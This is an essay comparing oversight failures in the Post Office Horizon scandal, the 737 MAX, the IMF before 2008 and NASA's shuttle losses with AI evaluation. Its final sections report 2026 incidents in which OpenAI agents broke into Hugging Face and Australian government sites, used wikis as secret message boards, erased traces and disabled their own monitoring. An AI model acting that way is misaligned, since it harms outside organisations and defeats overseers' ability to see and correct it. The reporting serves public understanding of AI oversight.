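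The presumption remains in place after an attempt to abolish it in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after discussions with a minister who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, cited the minister's letter to him about other countries. According to the letter, a system in Germany, for example, must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. He noted that criminal courts in such countries still function.

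### How the sub-postmasters broke the deadlock

The magazine Computer Weekly exposed the scandal in 2009, according to its article *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. Sub-postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance the same year, and members of Parliament gave them substantial support. Together they showed that unconnected people had reported the same kind of loss. The Post Office still denied that Horizon was to blame. After a BBC programme in August 2015, it said there was "no evidence" that computer faults had caused money to go missing in the branches concerned.

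In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point explanation of a blogger's claims about Horizon. One of her executives ordered an urgent review but told staff later that day to "stand down". The Post Office blacked out the reason in the emails it gave the court, and Fraser could think of no good reason for stopping the review. At about the same time, the board approved a strategy that described the Post Office's IT as "not fit for purpose".

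About 555 claimants eventually sued together, which gave them resources and legal powers that a single sub-postmaster lacked. The Post Office had to disclose documents, and the claimants' expert could search Fujitsu's incident reports and its log of known errors. Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon at Fujitsu, testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu's other witnesses disputed this before the trial but accepted it when they gave evidence. During the trial the Post Office asked the judge to withdraw from the case, and he refused. Fujitsu handed over about 5,000 more entries from its error log in September 2019, months after the hearings ended.

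In December 2019 Fraser found that bugs had caused errors in branch accounts many times. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Post Office's own expert had accepted that there was strong evidence of at least a dozen bugs with lasting effects on accounts. Fraser thought the version of Horizon in use since 2017 was far more robust, but the inquiry said in 2025 that later evidence from Fujitsu and sub-postmasters might undermine this conclusion.

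An authoritative diagnosis came about 19 years after the first complaints, and the response took even longer. Courts had convicted about 1,000 people, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*, and Parliament passed a law to exonerate them only after a television drama caused a public outcry in 2024. It is still not settled who was to blame. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the inquiry's five remaining volumes were unfinished and that he was still warning people he proposed to criticise.

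### The regulator and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had powers that the sub-postmasters lacked. It could demand Boeing's documents and refuse to certify an aircraft. But it had long allowed manufacturers' employees to carry out some of its checks, and from 2009 a unit inside Boeing chose and managed the employees who did them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

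The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Originally, MCAS acted only if the aircraft was climbing too steeply into the airflow and experiencing high acceleration, and it moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Because the software relied on one sensor and could act again after the pilots had corrected it, a single broken sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

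Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but few understood how it had changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function. Different groups at the agency received different pieces of information, so it was hard for anyone to see the overall risk. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It also found that the FAA's oversight office lacked experience in key technical areas. In 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

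In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee added evidence about whether the FAA's oversight was independent of Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, whose guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. So the agency depended on people Boeing could punish for being strict, and sometimes overruled its own specialists, who did not work for Boeing.

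On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew handled a false MCAS activation by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

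The aircraft was grounded about four and a half months after the first crash, too late to prevent the second but very fast compared with Horizon. A crash is impossible to overlook, and foreign regulators could act without waiting for the FAA. Airliners also carry flight recorders, which government investigators recover and read. If Boeing alone had held the recordings and had charged airlines for each request, it would have been much easier to blame the pilots.

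### What AI evaluators can see only with permission

By late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied the strongest AI models available to the public. The best open-weight models, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download, were Chinese and some months behind. The leading closed models run on computers belonging to the provider or a partner cloud company. Customers can save their own questions and the model's replies, as a sub-postmaster could print a transaction log.

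As with GPT-4o's flattery, such records can show that a model is misbehaving but seldom why. To find the cause, an outside investigator might want the model's full reasoning, its internal activity while it answered, and logs of what it did for other users. They might also want to test a version without the usual safeguards, or an unreleased one.

Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, get some of this material by agreement. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR said that OpenAI had given it access to confidential information, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't know what an evaluator would have published without such a condition. An evaluator might also soften its conclusions to keep its access, even if the provider didn't ask it to.

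Cooperation can still produce serious scrutiny. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR after its agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. The Post Office also brought in outside investigators when it hired forensic accountants in 2012, but it ended their work in 2015 while they were still raising questions about Horizon. A company can end an investigation it invited, whereas an accident investigator with legal powers can continue even if the company objects.

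### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The dispute over METR's sources inside OpenAI began a few weeks after that report. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information in an 8 October open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

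OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared or which policies they had broken.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and says OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

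These accounts are partly compatible. Sharing information was Korbak's job, but Korbak could still have broken a rule about how to do it. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, and a careless message about how its agents broke into another company could help somebody else do the same. But a company can stretch "sensitive information" to cover anything embarrassing. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge which happened without seeing the messages and the policy, and OpenAI controls access to both.

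The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is their impression, and no survey has tested it. But an employee who doesn't know what is allowed will probably say less than the rules permit, and may leave out a remark that would have helped an evaluator know where to look. Roll could tell a court about Fujitsu's remote access, and the court could compel other witnesses to respond. An employee talking to METR doesn't have a court to do that. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company, which would reduce METR's dependence on what individual employees feel free to say.

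### Where the comparison breaks down

The Horizon case had no equivalent of open-weight models. A researcher can download one, run it without telling its developer, and examine its internal activity while it answers, as Gorbett and colleagues did with their probes. The developer can't change or withdraw the researcher's copy. If Horizon had been open in this way, a sub-postmaster's expert could have tried to reproduce a fault years before the trial. But the weights usually come without the training data or a record of how the developer chose the rewards, so the cause of a fault may still be hard to find. A failure that appears only in the most capable models will also probably appear first in a closed one.

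AI users can also switch providers. A sub-postmaster had to use Horizon to run a post office, but someone who distrusts one chatbot's answer can put the same question to another within a minute. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Comparing answers is less useful when the models make the same mistake, as they often do. Switching is harder for an organisation that has built its work around one provider's agents, and it does not protect people who were never customers. Passengers on a 737 MAX did not choose its flight-control software, and Hugging Face was not using the agents that broke into its servers.

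Chatbot users can also compare their experiences much more easily than the sub-postmasters could. People posted GPT-4o's replies online within hours, and others could try the same questions. Sub-postmasters worked alone in separate branches and faced prosecution if the Post Office thought they were lying, so many had reason to pay up and keep quiet. But an agent that falsifies a company's accounts would leave its users in much the same position as the sub-postmasters. Few people would see the evidence, and an employee might well get the blame.

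In another respect, AI is harder to investigate than Horizon or MCAS. Fujitsu's engineers could trace a false shortfall to a particular error in the code, and Boeing's engineers had written down the conditions under which MCAS would act. An AI provider trains its model instead of writing out the model's behaviour, and may not know why the model did something even with every record available. With the logs, outside investigators could often establish what an agent did, just as the audit data established what happened at Lepton. To find out why, they might have to experiment on the model itself, which would again require the provider's permission.

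## Do institutions miss dangers for want of knowledge or want of will?

The sub-postmasters could not see Fujitsu's records, and few people at the FAA understood how MCAS had changed. Other institutions have failed to stop dangers that their members had noticed and could partly explain, which suggests they lacked the will to act rather than the knowledge.

A lack of knowledge is hard to tell apart from a lack of will, because an institution knows only what its members know and tell one another. When an economist sees a danger but keeps quiet to protect her career, her colleagues don't learn of it because she lacked the will to speak. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) before the 2008 financial crisis and NASA before the loss of two space shuttles are good test cases, since official investigators questioned the people involved and published what they found.

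### The IMF before 2008

The IMF monitors its member countries' economies, partly to warn them of trouble. The financial crisis began in mid-2007 and threatened the whole financial system by September 2008. In 2011 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund's main message from 2004 to 2007 had been overconfident. Fund staff had considered large financial institutions sound, endorsed the practices of the main financial centres and played down the risks from housing booms and new financial products.

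The evaluators blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit and similar group to argue only within its shared assumptions. IMF economists had similar backgrounds, as VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* points out, and most trusted market discipline to keep banks safe. The model they relied on in policy discussions represented money and asset markets only crudely. The evaluators did not think that the staff lacked skill or that a lack of data was a core reason for the failure. Figures on credit growth, leverage and household debt were available, and the staff ignored or misread many of them. In April 2008 the IMF estimated the financial sector's losses without having gained access to any new data.

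IMF staff deferred to the American, British and other authorities, who had better access to banking data and employed many well-qualified economists. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office suggests that this was "intellectual capture". The Fund had its own financial specialists, and its *Global Financial Stability Report* described some of the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis. But in one survey, almost half of the respondents from the departments that monitor individual countries said they seldom or never used that report. The Fund's assessments of the largest financial centres never included its discussion of those risks.

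Staff had reasons to keep quiet too. Several senior people felt that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Some thought they could not speak frankly to the Fund's largest shareholders because "you're owned by these governments". Staff and management said the United States applied no overt pressure, but some other large countries pushed hard for milder language.

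The Fund did raise the alarm about some emerging economies, where it had less data, so a shared training in economics can't by itself explain why it did not do the same for rich ones. The staff may have believed that crises happened only in emerging economies, or they may have found it safer to criticise small shareholders than large ones. The evaluation contains evidence for both. It puts analytical weaknesses "at the core" of the most obvious failures but describes its ranking of the causes as subjective. In a formal reply, IMF staff (2011) said they had mentioned many of the vulnerabilities in Britain and the United States but had misjudged how much these mattered to the system as a whole.

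### Rajan's warning

The IMF's chief economist and research director had seen more of the danger. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that changes in finance might have left economies more exposed to turmoil. He wanted policies that would give fund managers and bankers less reason to take excessive risks.

A fund manager who sells insurance against a rare disaster can have such a reason. Suppose that each year there is a 95% chance that the premiums add two percentage points to the fund's return and a 5% chance that a payout subtracts 50. On average the strategy loses 0.6 points a year. But the manager has a 77% chance of going five years without a payout, and will look skilled and collect bonuses in the meantime.

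Rajan presented the paper on 27 August 2005 at a Federal Reserve symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, honouring its departing chairman, Alan Greenspan. Rajan began the speech, published as *The Greenspan Era* (2005), by saying that the views were his own. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), he defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which held that private interest and technological change generally make people better off if the economy is stable. The economist Larry Summers objected to the paper's "slightly Luddite premise".

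In a later interview with Walker, *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*, Rajan said Greenspan had not been happy with the speech. He also remembered two people from the private sector saying "you've got to stop us from taking these risks". He said most others had assumed the cleverest firms would manage the risks, and had overlooked how bad the incentives were.

The IMF had an expert who noticed the danger, could explain much of it and was willing to raise it in front of the people responsible, but the Fund's message stayed overconfident for two more years. More financial specialists on the teams that assessed the United States and Britain would probably have improved the diagnosis, since those teams had the data but lacked a way to interpret it. A better diagnosis still might not have changed the outcome. The IMF can advise the American government but can't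 regulate American banks, and Kohn's reply suggests that a sharper warning might not have persuaded the Federal Reserve.

The sociologist Charles Perrow (2010) thought the bankers' own failure was one of will. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, he argues that financial elites changed the rules for personal gain, "fully aware" that this could harm their firms, their clients and the public. His claim does not extend to IMF economists, who had no bonuses tied to mortgage securities and could sincerely believe claims that bankers had an interest in making.

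### The night before Challenger

Each space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel booster rockets, which the contractor Morton-Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it, sealed each joint between segments. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

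Shuttle engineers had been finding damaged O-rings for years. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three very cold nights, they found that gas had eroded a primary ring and reached the secondary. They realised they needed to test how cold affected the seals, but they thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, and the tests had low priority. A year later, the forecast for Challenger's launch was colder still. On a conference call the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay and proposed not launching below 53°F (12°C).

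The engineers had little to support that figure. Roger Boisjoly, who argued most strongly for delay, later testified that he "had no data to quantify it" but knew the cold was "away from goodness". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately, and a senior vice president told the others to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers alone then voted, and chose to launch. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. When a NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected said afterwards that they had felt intimidated and had no numbers.

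Better evidence was available. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident, later compared every earlier launch. All four with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged launches would include all four of the coldest would be less than 1%. The commission chose that dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was. Even so, someone used to working with statistics could have charted all the launches that night, and the chart might have persuaded people whom Boisjoly's judgement did not.

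### How a fault becomes normal

The Rogers Commission pictured managers under pressure who broke rules and ignored their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected her own research to confirm this, but *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how the documents changed her mind. For example, the commission was angry that Mulloy had repeatedly "waived" a constraint on launching. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review, so issuing one meant following the rules. The commission had also cited a 1977 memo as calling the joint's design "unacceptable". In the memo, the word referred to the option of leaving the design unchanged, and the memo's author later helped carry out some of the changes he had listed.

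Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a "mistake, not misconduct", and called the process behind it "the normalization of deviance".

1. A shuttle comes back with damage that its design did not allow for, and engineers record a possible danger.
2. They analyse the damage and calculate that the joint can tolerate that much.
3. NASA classifies the problem as an acceptable risk, sometimes after a small repair, and flies again.
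4. The shuttle returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis.
5. Damage of that size now counts as expected. Slightly worse damage goes through the same steps, and the limit moves again.

This process can happen without anyone ignoring a warning. The warnings were also weaker than they look now, because a damaged joint was often followed by several flights without damage. Successful flights were poor evidence of safety. If each flight had a one in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without a loss.

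In Vaughan's account, two further conditions kept the process going. First, the engineers and managers had learned in the same profession to treat compromises between safety, cost and schedule as ordinary work. "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike", one NASA manager told her. Even the engineers who opposed the launch had written the analyses that accepted earlier damage. Second, the people who might have intervened received only summaries. Day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

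No women took part in the engineering decisions, and Vaughan considered whether including them would have changed the outcome. She thought women engineers would have held the same professional beliefs, although she later regretted not interviewing women elsewhere at NASA. A wider range of training would probably have mattered more than a wider range of backgrounds.

### Perrow's objection

Boisjoly, who had helped Vaughan with the technical details, complained that "You make us sound like puppets." Perrow (1999), in *Normal accidents*, makes a related criticism, that Vaughan's account leaves out the "extraordinary display of power" that overcame the engineers' objections. The engineers pounded tables and raised their voices, and their superiors overruled them. Those who later left the company described that night very differently from those who stayed. He writes that "We miss a great deal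 when we substitute culture for power". He also thinks writers on safety rarely ask how much efficiency should matter in a dangerous system, or who has the power to demand it.

Vaughan's cultural explanation is more convincing for the years before the Challenger launch, because power can't easily explain why Boisjoly himself accepted the damaged joints as a tolerable risk until the conference call on the final evening. Perrow's explanation, based on power, is more convincing for that evening, when Thiokol's managers excluded the engineers from the vote, which is hard to attribute to culture. But the engineers were less united than the commission made them seem. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, and the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch.

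The disagreement affects what a reformer should do. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that the threat of punishment deters people who know that what they are considering is wrong. It would do little to stop managers who sincerely thought the launch was safe. But other incentives had helped convince them that it was. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints, because if a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". He may have wanted to prevent an accident, but budget concerns determined which faults he studied.

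### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The original design did not allow for foam to strike the shuttle, but strikes happened often, and NASA came to treat them as a maintenance problem. When a large piece caused damage in October 2002, managers gave it a lower classification than earlier cases.

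This time far more people noticed, and they had two weeks instead of an evening. Engineers at several NASA centres began studying the impact without waiting for orders. They asked for military images of the wing, but managers cancelled the request and apologised to the Defense Department for not using the proper channels. Managers told another team to show a "mandatory need" for images but did not explain how. The team could not show that the wing was in danger without them. It relied instead on a computer model to assess an impact 400 times outside the model's validated limits.

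Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's leadership team, also had responsibilities for a later launch that a long investigation might have delayed. Other managers saw little use in a photograph because they assumed that nothing could be done for the crew even if the damage was serious. Safety representatives attended the meetings this time, but they only listened and agreed.

Columbia is therefore evidence against relying only on the number and variety of people watching for danger. People with different specialities became concerned independently in several places, but none of them could order a photograph of the shuttle. The managers also trusted an influential specialist in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, although he lacked the knowledge to judge damage to the different material on the front of the wing.

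The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". NASA had made many changes after 1986, but its new safety office lacked the direct authority across the agency that the Rogers Commission had recommended for an independent safety office. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors had pointed this out in 1990, and the board found the same arrangement still in place. The shuttle programme's budget had also fallen by 40% in real terms over the previous decade.

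Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the board's use of her theory is not independent support for it. The findings about funding and authority do not depend on her theory. They suggest that NASA knew for 17 years what was wrong with its safety system, because several panels had told it, but did not fix the most expensive part.

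### Disasters that nobody investigated

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, which makes their lessons hard to generalise. The Columbia board cites the sociologist Barry Turner, who studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that in each one people had ignored or misread warnings over a long period. This doesn't show how much ignoring warnings raises the risk of disaster, because he studied only cases that ended badly. Suppose that 10 organisations in 1,000 have a disaster, and nine of the 10 had ignored warnings. If 891 of the other 990 had ignored warnings too, the risk was 1% whether or not an organisation ignored them. Measuring the effect of ignoring warnings would require studying the 990 as well, but organisations that avoid disaster don't get public inquiries.

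The case against uniform institutions has the same gap. Presumably, many central banks and engineering firms employ people with similar degrees who rarely contradict their superiors, and most of these institutions have avoided catastrophe. The IMF evaluation found groupthink before the crisis, but it can't show how often groupthink does no harm.

Knowing the outcome also makes the decisive warning stand out. Over 700 shuttle parts carried the same official failure rating as the boosters, so a memo predicting "catastrophe" if the joints failed was less alarming to its readers than it seems now. Hindsight similarly makes Rajan's paper stand out from warnings that came to nothing. Before 2008, the IMF was worried mainly about global trade imbalances and a sudden fall in the dollar.

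Comparing decisions within one institution avoids part of this problem. NASA halted flights, sometimes for months, when it found faulty wiring and, on another occasion, cracks in a part of the fuel lines' supports. It had also postponed Challenger's final launch three times. An agency that always put its schedule first would not have accepted these delays. NASA responded well when a fault could clearly lead to disaster, but badly when the link was uncertain and every earlier flight had survived.

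The Columbia board also looked at organisations that had not failed. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders encourage dissent and expect managers to look harder for problems themselves when nobody dissents. The navy also keeps decisions about technical requirements away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Air Force rockets checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The rockets differed in other ways, though, and the board chose these organisations because they had succeeded, which creates the opposite bias to studying only failures. Still, they show that strict, hierarchical organisations can handle dangerous technology well when their checkers have their own authority and money.

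### How far knowledge and will can be separated

Lack of knowledge and lack of will are easiest to tell apart in a single decision, by asking whether the people in charge would have acted differently had they believed the danger was real. Mulloy and Thiokol's managers almost certainly would have. They had nothing to gain from destroying a shuttle, so their immediate failure was that they didn't believe the danger. If Perrow is right about the bankers, they would have acted the same way regardless, because they could keep their bonuses while others bore much of the loss.

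The distinction between lacking knowledge and lacking will weakens over the years, because what people want affects what they find out. NASA did not pay for the cold tests, and IMF economists did not read their colleagues' work on financial risk. When each institution had to decide, it lacked knowledge it could have had. An inquiry that examined the previous ten years, rather than only the last decision, would recommend changes to budgets and careers as well as better information.

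The burden of proof connects knowledge and will most directly. Suppose the engineers' evidence had put the chance of losing Challenger in the cold at 20%. Nobody could have shown that the launch was safe, because the risk was far too high, or that it was unsafe, because the shuttle would probably survive. NASA normally asked its engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but before the Challenger and Columbia accidents it asked them to prove that it was unsafe. Frances Kelsey could stop thalidomide with incomplete evidence because the burden of proof was on its manufacturer.

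Like Boisjoly, the OpenAI staff who found the April 2025 update of GPT-4o slightly off had experience but no numbers to support their judgment. If AI use reduces that kind of experience, fewer people will have such doubts, and no longer requiring objectors to prove a fault can't help when nobody objects. But training more people to notice problems would achieve little at a company that releases a model unless somebody can prove it is faulty. Incentives deserve more attention when a release brings in users immediately and the harm comes later or falls on someone else, because the company's position is then closer to the bankers' than to NASA's.

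## Who noticed the AI agents that misbehaved in 2026, and how fast

In 2026, several companies' AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems. These were alignment failures because nobody had told the agents to do this, and they harmed outsiders. Some cases left dated records, which make it possible to measure how long people took to notice and to ask what delayed them. The most complete records concern a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

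### The Medicare portal, day by day

In June, OpenAI had an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. According to the article, the access happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. In California, it was still the morning of 18 June.

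OpenAI did not notice at the time that its agents had breached Australian government websites. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company searched the records of billions of training and test runs for other incidents. Its security team had written up the Medicare case by 12 August. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company says it learned of the breaches in mid-August.

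At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the reported weakness on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Albanese, who was in New York for the United Nations, made it public on 24 September Australian time. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that day that the agents might have compromised three other government systems.

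The sequence took 97 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The Australian government accounts for the last 14 days.

The access seems to have lasted about an hour, so nobody had a chance to stop it. It did little damage because the agent was looking for statistics. When a failure ends that quickly, people can only fix the weakness and prevent a repeat. An agent with worse aims could have returned many times in 54 days.

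Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had needed time to investigate and wanted to give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An agency can start looking for a weakness in its own website before it knows everything about how an agent found it, though a false alarm would also have done harm. On 6 October, as lawmakers questioned its chief strategy officer, OpenAI conceded that it had handled the matter badly (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

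### What remains in dispute

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that the agent may not have needed to bypass any protection. But OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" in its email, and Services Australia's staff confirmed that one existed. Both accounts could be right, since a badly configured website can also have a security vulnerability.

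People also disagreed about whether the agent had written files to the server. Albanese said it had, but Martin suggested that the files might be chart images that the portal produced automatically for any visitor. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had created a small test file and read it back, which is fairly good evidence for at least one file because the company had no obvious reason to invent it. In the same email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Outsiders could not check any of this when Martin wrote, because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

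The number of agencies to count is also unclear. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural. Smalley and Greig name New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department as well as Medicare. OpenAI judged the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to disclose because it "seemed consistent with public access". But Information Age describes a failed attempt to get non-public data there, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found public records of agents probing the institute's site for weaknesses. On 2 October OpenAI revealed another hack of an Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

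### What outsiders found first

Outside researchers and journalists published a good deal that neither OpenAI nor any government had disclosed. In early September they revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. OpenAI had known about this for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). SiliconANGLE reports that the company had regarded it as another example of misbehaviour it had already documented rather than as a security incident. Researchers also found at least ten more sites that agents had used for unauthorised communication, according to iTnews' *OpenAI rogue agent activity wider-ranging than disclosed*.

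Transluce and its collaborators then searched a Portuguese web archive and the records of another public website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack it. The agents had apparently been trying to answer a question from a public test of web research, about school counsellors and bullying. Over 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI. The researchers told the department about the requests on 25 September, 100 days later, and it replied that it had seen no effect on its services.

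They also found failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada in May and June, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Less serious activity had reached the sites of the White House and several federal departments. They did not find that agents had obtained non-public information in any of these cases.

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, began its own search after the Australian news. Within days it had traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Again, most of the data was public. The company found that agents had erased traces of their activity, but it couldn't tell whether they had done so deliberately (The Straits Times, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report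 says*).

Much of the evidence had been in public archives for months, and investigators found it within days once they knew what to look for. Diagnosing the behavior was harder. Cable and colleagues write that they can't tell what some of the requests were for without the agents' written reasoning, which the provider holds. OpenAI said that much of the activity Transluce described overlapped with cases it was already investigating, and that its review would take months. If those cases did overlap, the outsiders made these incidents public sooner but did not discover all of them first.

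### OpenAI's own disclosures

The Hugging Face case shows that a company can notice a problem without understanding it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. By 4 July, the agents' activity had crashed the internal service that hosted the board. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. Those leading the response did not know what the first team had seen. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

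The agents entered Hugging Face's systems over the following days, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, which they linked to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. California stated in its legal complaint that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from the victim. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed first.

OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 October, OpenAI also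 described recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

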